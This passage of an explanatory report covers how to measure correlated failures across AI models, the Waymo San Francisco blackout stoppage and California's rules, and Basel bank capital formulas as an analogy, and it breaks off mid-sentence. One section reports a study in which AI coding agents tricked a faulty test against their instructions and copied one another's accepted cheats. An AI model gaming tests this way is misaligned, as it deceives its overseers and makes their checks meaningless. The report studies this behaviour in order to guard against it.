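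Like the failure correlation, CAPA would make a poor cap by itself, because it can fall while more errors get through both models.

### The baseline of independence

The baseline of independence is the amount of agreement a researcher assumes unrelated systems would show. The baselines used by Kim and Goel adjust for the models' accuracy but treat all questions as equally hard. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and one of them, Nikhil Garg, later helped show how much it matters.

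Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with item response theory, a statistical method for analysing test results. The chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated these quantities from the models' answers. They then subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result and measured the correlation between these differences for each pair of models.

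The models looked strongly correlated without the difficulty term $d_i$, as in the earlier research. Adding the term shrank the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this baseline, many models had seemed alike largely because they succeeded on easy questions and failed on hard ones, as even separately written programs do.

However, this method estimates how hard each question is from the same models it compares. If every model had learned the same falsehood, they would all miss questions about it. The method would classify those questions as hard and leave the shared error out of the measured correlation.

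Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any correlation. For example, a baseline could give each question a hidden label that lists exactly which models will fail it. Once the label is known, each model's chance of failing is either 0 or 1, so learning that one model failed reveals nothing more about the others, and the models count as independent. No real analysis uses such labels, but each extra feature makes a baseline more like one that does. When Jo and colleagues allowed for more kinds of ability, the remaining correlations on both leaderboards moved towards zero.

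When the models tested are too similar, question difficulty can seem to explain all their shared errors. Suppose a researcher tests five copies of one model. All five pass or fail each question together, so every question looks either trivial or impossible. If the researcher adds other models that can answer some of the "impossible" questions, the results show that the five copies fail together more often than difficulty alone would explain.

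When Jo and colleagues analysed only the OpenAI models on HELM, the correlations fell to little more than noise. Correlations among the OpenAI models appeared when models from other companies were added. The same thing happened with 40 closely related programs trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A developer that tested only its own family of models could therefore report low correlation because those models were so similar.

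For HELM, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to detect their dependence. The results were clearer for the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their strengths. Jo and colleagues took this as evidence of some real excess similarity. They recommend choosing baselines for theoretical reasons, reporting the results for every reasonable baseline and investigating any disagreement between those results.

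Question difficulty can also be estimated from people's answers instead of models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 questions, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli grouped the questions by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors within the groups. The average correlation between models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06 after shuffling, whereas it would have stayed close to 0.39 if human difficulty were the main reason for the shared errors.

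The results from Jo and Kohli can both be right, because a question can be easy for people and hard for every model. Under Jo's baseline, such a question counts as difficult, while under Kohli's, the models' failures on it count as a shared flaw. Kohli's baseline is more useful to a regulator deciding whether models can replace people, because it identifies mistakes that people would not have made. But it depends on the human labels. Kohli counted any departure from the majority opinion as an error, and about half the wrong labels on questions that all nine models missed were "contradiction". The models may have used that label more broadly than people did.

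### One pair against three baselines

Suppose an insurer tests a model and its checker on 10,000 claims. Each fails on 500, including 100 on which both fail. A regulator has capped the coincidence ratio at 2. This ratio is the number of joint failures divided by the number expected if the two failed independently.

If every claim were equally hard, the expected number of joint failures would be 25, so the ratio is 4. But 1,000 of the claims are handwritten. Each system fails on 300 of those and on 200 of the 9,000 typed claims. Calculating the expected number separately for each group gives 90 + 4.4, or about 94. Three hundred of the handwritten claims are also in a foreign language, and each system fails on 150 of them. Treating these as a third group raises the expected number to about 112.

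| What the baseline allows for | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed | Coincidence ratio | Cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each system's overall failure rate | 25 | 100 | 4.0 | Fails |
| Handwriting as well | 94 | 100 | 1.06 | Passes |
| Handwriting and language as well | 112 | 100 | 0.90 | Passes |

A developer could control the result by choosing the baseline, and the effect can be just as large with real models. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) compared pairs drawn from 395 models on 27,842 questions and found a median CAPA of 0.498. After an adjustment for difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. These are different statistics, but a regulator who capped excess agreement at 0.1 would reject the median pair on the first and accept it on the second.

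A cap on the joint failure rate avoids the problem because it needs no baseline. The insurer's two systems failed together on 1% of claims, and those 100 customers received a wrong decision whether or not handwriting was the reason.

Such a cap is harder to meet for a service that handles difficult cases, even if its systems are as independent as possible. A customer whose claim is wrongly refused is no better off because the claim was hard to read, though the cap may seem unfair to the developer. A regulator can allow for difficulty by testing the people who would otherwise do the work. If experienced staff got 2% of the same claims wrong, a joint failure rate of 1% might be acceptable.

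Baselines are still useful for checking developers' claims and choosing remedies. When a developer multiplies two failure rates to claim a low combined rate, the simplest baseline is the right check because it uses the same multiplication. The insurer's developer would have predicted 25 joint failures and found 100, and a baseline that allowed for handwriting would hide that mistake. A more detailed baseline helps in choosing a remedy. Handwriting explains most of the excess, so a checker from another company might help little unless it read handwriting better. Sending handwritten claims to staff would probably remove most of the joint failures.

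A baseline fitted to ordinary questions cannot predict how models will fail together when the inputs are faulty. Zinner also gave models severely conflicting instructions, and their joint failures rose about 4.3-fold (95% interval 3.4 to 5.9). Zinner cautions that this result does not show how often such conflicts occur in real use.

### How many independent models a panel is worth

Several researchers express correlation as an effective number of models. If $n$ models vary equally and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $[1+(n-1)\rho]/n$ times that of a single model. For independent models it would be $1/n_{\text{eff}}$ times. Setting the two equal gives

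$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) asked five small models whether each of about 65,000 Linux software packages was relevant to cryptography. The correlation $\rho$ among the models was about 0.52, so the five were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. As the number of models $n$ grows, the effective number $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones.

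Hirsch and colleagues calculated that figure from all the models' votes, including correct ones, so it does not measure shared errors. Five perfect models would always vote the same way and would therefore have an effective number of 1. After the researchers improved their prompts, the majority vote matched the best single model's accuracy of 85% and found more of the relevant packages.

Kohli applied the formula to errors alone. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel answered 72.0% of questions correctly, and its best member answered 71.8% correctly. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

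The effective number is a useful warning to anyone considering paying for a tenth model, but it has weaknesses as a regulatory limit. It doesn't account for accuracy, so a developer could raise it by adding inaccurate models whose errors differ from the others'. It also assumes that all pairs of models are about equally correlated, whereas the correlations between Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. However, a second method without that assumption gave nearly the same effective number, 2.16.

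The effective number also does not determine how often a panel fails. Both three-system panels in the earlier example have an effective number of about 1.5, but a majority vote makes three times as many errors in one as in the other.

Treating a panel as $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent models also gives the wrong joint failure rate. Kohli's nine models were wrong on 32% of questions on average, and 2.18 independent models with that error rate would all fail on about 8.6%. All nine actually failed on 5.1%. If the nine had been independent, they would all have failed on fewer than one question in 1,000. The effective number therefore gives a much better estimate than assuming full independence, but counting the joint failures directly is more accurate.

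### Forecasting errors and patterns in writing

Agreement among models can be hard to interpret even when the outcome is known. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events that had already been decided. The models came from different companies, but their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concluded that the three behaved like a single forecaster with some noise.

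Zero is the wrong baseline for these correlations. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters pick numbers unrelated to each other or to the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ 0.29, or 0.86. Two people guessing blindly could therefore have more strongly correlated errors than Spiro's models.

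Other results from the same experiment are better evidence of a shared fault. On average, each of the three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this error, because all three models err in the same direction.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, from September 2026, tried to predict shared errors without using test answers. It compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. A compression program, like those that make zip files, can store two texts in less space if they share patterns. The researchers measured the space saved for each pair of models, then adjusted for the saving they would expect from the texts' length and characters.

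Pairs of models that wrote less alike also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The average correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. When they used the measure of difference in writing to choose groups of five models, majority votes gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy.

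A reduction of one error in ten is useful, and the method is easy to apply because it needs no answer key. But a correlation of −0.22 leaves about 95% of the variation in shared errors unexplained. A developer could use the measure to decide which pairs to test, but a regulator could not safely accept it in place of a joint failure rate.

### Models change

A measured joint failure rate applies only to the model versions tested, and suppliers soon replace those. If two suppliers each update their models every three months at different times, the pair changes eight times a year.

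Testing each model alone may not reveal an increase in shared errors. Suppose a model and its checker each fail on 1% of cases, and fail together on 0.1%. An update to the model fixes some errors and introduces others, leaving its failure rate at 1%, but many of the new errors are on cases where the checker also fails. The joint failure rate rises to 0.5%. The supplier's accuracy report would show no difference, even though five times as many errors would get past the checker.

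### Tests run out of errors

As models improve, they answer nearly every question on a test correctly, and too few errors remain to compare. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are near the highest level the test seems to allow. They compared the best and fifth-best scores on 60 tests and found that nearly half were saturated. Older tests were more likely to be saturated. Keeping the questions private made little difference, but tests compiled by experts lasted longer.

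Saturation harms measurements of joint failure more than measurements of accuracy, because joint failures are rarer. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of cases, and a tester gives them 1,000 questions and finds one joint failure. The 95% interval for the true joint failure rate then runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. If the models failed independently, the rate would be 0.01%, so the coincidence ratio could be anywhere from 0.25 to 56. The writing-pattern study excluded one set of mathematics problems from part of its analysis because too few groups of five models all failed on the same problem.

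Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key. Removing those questions barely changed the results, because the models made so many mistakes of their own. But if 0.5% of a key is wrong, two perfect models will both appear to fail on 0.5% of questions, which would breach a joint failure limit of 0.1%.

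A tester can switch to harder questions, but joint failure rates from the old and new tests are not comparable, because a higher rate on the new test might mean only that its questions are harder. Running both tests on the same models during the changeover would show how much of the difference came from the questions.

### Agents learn from each other's failures

All the measurements so far come from models that answered separately. AI agents increasingly read and build on one another's work, which can make them fail together even if they wouldn't have when working separately.

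*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automated tests wrongly rejected correct code. An agent could pass that test only by writing code to trick it, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

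Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. If two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat on about 0.5% of problems. If the second agent saw the first agent's accepted cheat and then cheated 94% of the time, both would cheat on about 6.6% of problems, roughly thirteen times as often.

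Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record also cheated, although the record nearly always marked it as rejected. A company that measured only how often its reviewer caught cheating would have concluded that the safeguard worked almost perfectly.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the round after the cheat was planted to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

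Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It may not be safe in other settings, since Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. In the large networks, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work.

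Testing agents separately can miss most of the risk. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during tests. To set a limit on joint failure, a tester could plant one bad result in the shared record and count how many agents copied it within a fixed time. The count would apply only to that arrangement of agents, because the same models might fail together more or less often if the developer changed which agents could see whose work, how the record labelled it or whether agents could warn one another.

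## Driverless cars that stop at the same time

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo runs about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many of them stopped at junctions or in traffic lanes. This was a fleet-wide failure because the cars do not serve as backups for one another. Hundreds of taxis stopping within the same few hours can block ambulances and fire engines, a more serious problem than the nuisance caused by one.

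### The stoppage

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. The company added this check early on as a precaution, and it had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). On 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that the remote workers fell behind.

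Waymo (2026) filed a timeline with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Some signals went dark around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and that the company logged as needing outside help. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, later mistakenly described these as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more cars than Waymo had in the area. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the other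 cars, at least 63 by SFCTA's count.

The commission had also asked how long the stoppages lasted. Waymo gave no durations in its filing, and at a city hearing in March it again declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Without durations, nobody outside Waymo can work out how many cars were stopped at once. The average number is the rate of stops multiplied by their average length, and 1,593 stops in 11 hours is about 2.4 per minute. An average stop of two minutes would mean that about five cars were stopped at once on average, while 30 minutes would mean about 72. The evening peak would have been higher in either case.

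The city's evidence suggests that some stops were long. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

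Poor mobile connections may have made the delays worse. A Waymo spokesperson said in a statement carried by LightSource that the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. The January filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention connectivity, so how much connectivity contributed is unknown. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

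### How a queue can stop a fleet

In a simple model, remote help can turn a small difficulty into a large one. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote workers, who each take a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, each car drives for two hours between requests. About eight requests arrive each minute and the workers start on each one immediately, so about eight cars are waiting for an answer at any time.

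In a blackout, each car might drive for only 20 minutes before needing help again. If all 1,000 cars were moving, they would send 50 requests a minute, so a queue would form. It would stop growing only when 600 cars were stopped, because the other 400 would send just 20 requests a minute. Each stopped car would wait about half an hour. Requests per moving car would rise sixfold, while the number of stopped cars would rise from eight to 600. With 60 workers, about 50 cars would be stopped.

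Remote help is each car's backup. The power cut made the cars need that help and also overloaded it, so the stoppage was a layered failure as well as a fleet-wide one.

Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). According to SFCTA, however, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio at the hearing. A Waymo manager said at the hearing that the company analyses demand and can provide more remote help. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate companies' use of remote assistance.

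Waymo's main fixes reduce how often its cars ask for help. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the model, cutting requests to one per car per hour would let the original 20 workers keep up. Waymo says it has also improved its staffing for major incidents, but at the hearing it could not say how many people it had added.

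### Why an average rate misses the event

Suppose each of 1,000 cars fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one car stops per day, and a day when more than five stop comes less than once in four years. If the failures are fully correlated, all 1,000 cars stop together on one day in 1,000. Both cases have the same failure rate per car, and the same rate per mile if the cars drive equally far.

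Cars block the streets for much longer in total when they all fail at once. Suppose the company has ten recovery crews, and each takes half an hour to clear a car. When cars fail one at a time, each blocks the road for about half an hour, which adds up to 500 hours over 1,000 days. When all 1,000 fail together, the crews need 50 hours to clear them and the average car waits about 25, so the same number of failures causes roughly 25,000 hours of blockage.

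Even this may be optimistic. In a post for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard if the company handles each car independently.

The December stoppage would barely show in an annual average. A fleet of 1,000 cars has 365,000 car-days in a year, so counting all 829 cars as failed for the whole day would raise the year's failure rate by only 0.23 percentage points. Crash statistics could miss the event because a car that stops and waits may not hit anything. Waymo says that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. That is a large benefit, but the cars could still sometimes block the streets together.

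Large fleets also produce less evidence about such events than their mileage suggests. If a whole fleet can fail on the same day, each day is one test, however many cars are driving. By the rule of three, a year without a fleet-wide stoppage supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that stoppages happen on no more than about one in 122 days. If there was no major blackout that year, it also provides little evidence of how the fleet would handle one.

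### What California requires

Part of the problem already fitted the Public Utilities Commission's 2024 definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative at a conference on 9 January 2026 declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Three weeks after the conference, the company voluntarily disclosed the 1,593 stops but maintained that such data in its quarterly reports are confidential.

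Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no issues the current rulemaking needed to address. It also opposed any required response time for passenger support, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars handle more by themselves. This is a good argument against fixing the number of staff, but a weaker one against a maximum wait, which a company can meet by hiring people or by building cars that need less help.

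The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues operating permits, announced new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It had proposed them in April 2025, so they did not begin as a response to the blackout. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the requirements for robotaxis in service and takes some definitions and duties from *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

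| Subject | Requirement | Limit on stopped cars or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Staff answer within 30 seconds | None |
| Voice link at the car | Responders reach remote staff within 30 seconds | None |
| Official message to avoid an area | Company instructs its fleet within two minutes | None |
| Remote assistants | Company describes how it decides how many it needs | No minimum number |
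| Immobilised cars | Company reports each case, with the minutes stopped | No maximum number |

The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July. KQED traces the requirement to answer within 30 seconds to AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV changed the wording of the draft rules on avoiding an area to match that law after commenters objected that the rules went beyond it. The DMV therefore made that change for legal consistency, not because it had calculated how much obstruction a city can cope with.

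The 30-second rule directly addresses the dispatcher's 53-minute wait. The two-minute rule covers sending the instruction but not clearing the area, so a car that is waiting for a remote worker may receive the instruction and still be unable to leave.

The definition of immobilisation would also exclude more than 96% of the 1,593 stops in December. A car counts only if it stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it away. The excluded cars eventually drove on by themselves. A car could block a fire engine for 40 minutes and still go unreported if it drove on after receiving its confirmation.

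The reports must flag cases where several of a company's cars are immobilised and blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other. This would catch a cluster at one junction but not 100 cars at 100 junctions more than 50 metres apart. However, each report from a commercial fleet also gives the time, place and duration, so the DMV could count how many cars were immobilised across the city at any moment.

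The DMV can respond by reducing the number of cars a company may operate in an area, and can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The rules include no threshold for how many stopped cars would justify this. A company therefore cannot know in advance how many the DMV will tolerate, and the DMV has to decide after something has gone wrong.

### What a fleet-wide limit could count

The most direct limit would cap the number of cars blocking traffic at once in one area. A regulator could base the cap on how fast crews can clear the cars. If crews can remove 20 cars an hour from a district, and the fire department needs the streets clear within an hour, the cap would be 20.

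The cap also implies a maximum fleet size, which depends on the share of cars that could plausibly stop together. A company could operate 400 cars in the district if it can show that no event would stop more than 5% of them, but only 20 if one event could stop them all. A company that wanted a larger fleet would have to produce evidence about correlation. Hector Castellanos, a rideshare driver, told Axios that California should limit self-driving cars to 5% of the state's rideshare vehicles. That limit would be easier to enforce, but it is a proxy threshold, and a company could stay within it while concentrating its cars in one city.

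A limit on the number of cars stopped at once also needs a time limit. A hundred cars stopped for three minutes and ten cars stopped for half an hour both make 300 car-minutes of blockage, but only the second group could hold up an ambulance for half an hour. The time should count for any car blocking a lane, whether or not it later drives away. A two-minute threshold is probably too short, since it would include many ordinary traffic delays.

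A minimum capacity for remote help is a useful limit because a regulator can test it before an emergency. A company could simulate a blackout in which every car in a district requests help, and measure the longest wait. Hiring enough people to pass the test might be wasteful. If 800 cars requested help at once and each request took a minute to handle, answering them all within two minutes would take 400 workers. The company could instead reduce the number of requests, or take cars off the road before the queue became dangerous. In December, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began. A rule could require suspension as soon as waits passed five minutes, with the cars parking out of traffic where possible.

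Any limit on stopping gives companies a reason to make their cars less cautious. A car that crosses a junction with failed traffic signals without asking for help will not add to the queue of requests, but it may hit someone. Waymo's updates are meant to let its cars cross "more decisively", so a regulator should check the crash record at failed signals as well as the number of stops. A fleet-wide limit would also not replace rules for individual cars. The day before the March hearing, a single stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

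### One correction for every car

Cars in a fleet can fail together because they are alike, but this also lets their owner fix them all at once. After the blackout, Waymo could send the same update to every car, while a city that wanted human drivers to handle dark signals better would have to reach each driver.

This benefit is largest for faults that appear in one car at a time. Suppose a fault stops one car a day in a fleet of 1,000, and the company notices the first case and fixes every car a week later. The fault causes about eight stoppages. Now suppose ten companies run 100 cars each, and each has a different fault that strikes its cars at the same rate. Each company waits ten days on average for its first case, and together they have about 17 stoppages before all ten faults are fixed. The uniform fleet's fault is fixed sooner because a failure in any one car leads to a fix for all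 1,000.

When one event triggers the fault everywhere, the correction comes too late for that event and helps only with later ones like it. The next event may be different. For example, marking a region as blacked out would do little for cars that needed remote help after an earthquake cut the mobile network. A second company's cars might handle dark traffic signals better, but they would also have trouble if they depended on the same network.

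Updates can themselves cause a fleet-wide failure, which is a reason to send them to a few cars first. If a bad update made each car fail on one day in ten, a week's trial on ten cars would reveal it more than 99.9% of the time. But when the update is good, the other 990 cars wait a week for the repair. Such a trial would also not have revealed the December problem, which required both a blackout and hundreds of cars waiting in the same queue.

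## How financial regulators put numbers on correlated losses

A bank that lends to a thousand companies has a similar problem to an operator of a thousand driverless cars. In most years only a few borrowers default (fail to repay), and the interest from the others covers the loss. In a recession many default together. International bank rules have included a formula for this risk since 2004. It requires a bank to hold more capital if its borrowers are likely to default together, but it sets no limit on the correlation itself. Capital is money that can absorb losses before the bank fails to pay its own debts.

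The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks. The committee's 2005 paper, *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*, explains the formula. Under this "internal ratings-based" (IRB) approach, each bank estimates its own borrowers' chances of default, and the regulators supply the correlation.

### One factor behind every default

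The model assumes that a company defaults when its assets become worth less than it owes. Over a year, the change in company $i$'s asset value has two parts:

$$A_i = \sqrt{R}\,Z + \sqrt{1-R}\,\varepsilon_i$$

$Z$ is the state of the economy, which is the same for every company, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the company's own luck. Both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The asset correlation, $R$, determines how much the economy affects each company. Companies' outcomes are independent when $R$ is 0, and all companies rise and fall together when it is 1.

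The regulators then imagine a year so bad that a worse one comes only once in a thousand years, which is the 99.9% level. If a borrower's ordinary chance of default is $p$, its chance in that year is

$$P = N\!\left(\frac{G(p)+\sqrt{R}\;G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right)$$

where $N$ turns a point on the bell curve into a probability and $G$ does the reverse. The capital required is the share of a defaulted loan that the bank expects to lose, multiplied by $P - p$. The formula subtracts $p$ because banks should already cover average losses from income and provisions. A further adjustment for the length of the loan is left out below.

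For loans to companies, $R$ runs from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest:

$$R = 0.12\,w + 0.24\,(1-w), \qquad w = \frac{1-e^{-50p}}{1-e^{-50}}$$

A financially weak company is more likely to fail because of its own problems, so its survival depends less on the economy. For a similar reason, regulators assign a correlation up to 4 percentage points lower to companies with annual sales below €50 million.

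### One portfolio, several correlations

Suppose a bank lends £1 million to each of 1,000 large companies. Each company has a 1% chance of defaulting in a year, and the bank loses 40% of any loan that defaults. The bank therefore loses an average of £4 million a year.

1. With $p$ at 1%, the Basel function gives a correlation of 19.3%.
2. In the one-in-a-thousand year, 14.0% of the companies default, or 140 instead of the usual 10.
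3. The bank loses £56.1 million. After subtracting the £4 million average, it must hold £52.1 million of capital.

The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the current chapter of the rules, requires banks to multiply the correlation $R$ by 1.25 when they lend to regulated financial firms with at least $100 billion in assets, or to unregulated financial firms of any size. If all 1,000 borrowers were such firms, the correlation would be 24.1%.

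| Borrowers | Asset correlation | Defaults in a one-in-a-thousand year | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 0 | 21 | £4.4 million |
| Lowest correlation for large companies | 12% | 90 | £32.1 million |
| Large companies with a 1% chance of default | 19.3% | 140 | £52.1 million |
| Large financial firms with the same chance | 24.1% | 176 | £66.6 million |

Average losses are the same in every row. The multiplier raises the capital requirement by 28%. A bank that wrongly assumed independence would hold less than a tenth of what the formula requires for ordinary large companies.

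The asset correlation is much larger than the failure correlation it produces. At an asset correlation of 19.3%, two of these companies default in the same year about 0.033% of the time. That is 3.3 times the rate if defaults were independent, but the failure correlation is only about 0.023. A regulator that used Basel's 19.3% as a cap on the failure correlation between two AI systems would allow about eight times as much failure correlation as the bank rule assumes.

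### Where the values came from

The correlations for companies came from default records held by supervisors in the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries. In those records, correlation fell as the chance of default rose. It also appeared to rise with company size, although the Basel Committee called that evidence "not completely conclusive" and relied partly on intuition.

For loans to individuals, the Committee chose correlations that made its formula roughly reproduce the amounts of capital that large international banks had calculated for themselves. It also fitted correlations to supervisors' records of past losses. The resulting correlations were 15% for mortgages and 4% for credit cards and similar lending. This kept the rule close to what banks already did, but if the banks had all underestimated the same danger, the rule would have partly repeated their mistake. An AI regulator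 who calibrated a limit to developers' own risk estimates would have the same problem.

The Committee chose 99.9% as the level of safety to require, setting it high partly to allow for errors in the model and in the banks' estimates. Nobody has a thousand years of loan records, so the number of defaults in a one-in-a-thousand year has to be extrapolated using a bell curve. The rule includes a safety margin for this, but a developer who multiplies two error rates to claim one failure in a million usually includes no such margin.

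### What calm years hide

The 2008 financial crisis showed how misleading correlations estimated in good times can be. Analysts had judged securities built from American mortgages using records from years when house prices were mostly rising and defaults in different parts of the country looked largely unrelated. When prices fell nationwide, defaults in those different areas rose together.

This can happen with the loan portfolio even if the model is exactly right. Suppose the true asset correlation is 19.3%, but the supervisor's records include none of the worst tenth of years. Ten years of records have a 35% chance of missing them all. Those years account for about 45% of all defaults, so the average default rate appears to be 0.6% instead of 1%. Fitting the model to the remaining years gives an asset correlation of about 9%. The bank would then hold about £17 million of capital, a third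 of what it needs.

Share prices also become more correlated under stress. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, examined the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. The average correlation between two companies' returns was 0.18 in calm periods and 0.48 in the most turbulent tenth of the period. Joint failures among language models can also jump under stress, as they did when Zinner gave models conflicting instructions. A regulator who measures AI systems only in ordinary use could therefore set a limit that they meet easily in normal conditions but exceed under stress.

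After the crisis, the Committee added the 1.25 multiplier. In the 2005 version, a loan to a bank had the same correlation as a loan to any other large borrower with the same chance of default.

### Charging for correlation

A capital charge lets a bank decide whether lending to 1,000 large financial firms is worth an extra £14.5 million of capital, whereas a cap on correlation would forbid some of those loans however profitable they were. Under a charge, the regulator doesn't have to decide how much correlation society should accept, but it still has to choose a value for $R$. If that value is too low, every bank using it will be short of capital at the same time.

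The Basel charge also does little to discourage concentration. The capital required for a loan depends only on that loan, so a bank must hold the same amount against it whether its other borrowers are in fifty industries or one. The Committee chose this design because a rule based on each bank's whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. Supervisors are supposed to deal with unusually concentrated banks separately. A similar charge on each AI deployment would be easy to run, but a hospital would pay the same for a model that every other hospital uses as for one that few others use. To discourage concentration, the charge would have to rise with the model's market share.

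Holding capital also helps only if money can repair the damage. It works for banks because a loan loss is a sum of money. An AI company could set aside a fund to compensate people, but the fund would not help an ambulance get through a street blocked by stopped cars.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, try to adapt the bank formula to AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They replace the chance of default, the share lost and the amount lent with the chance of a harmful action, its severity and how far it can spread. They conclude that nothing can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible, and recommend limiting dependence on any single model before anything goes wrong. That conclusion rests partly on their assumption that a reviewer cannot stop an irreversible action in time. The argument is weaker where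 a person can approve a large payment before it leaves the bank. Their numbers are illustrative and do not provide a value for the limit.

### The same model for language-model errors

The one-factor model also describes AI systems that get the same questions wrong. In February 2026, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, gave each language model a hidden score on each question:

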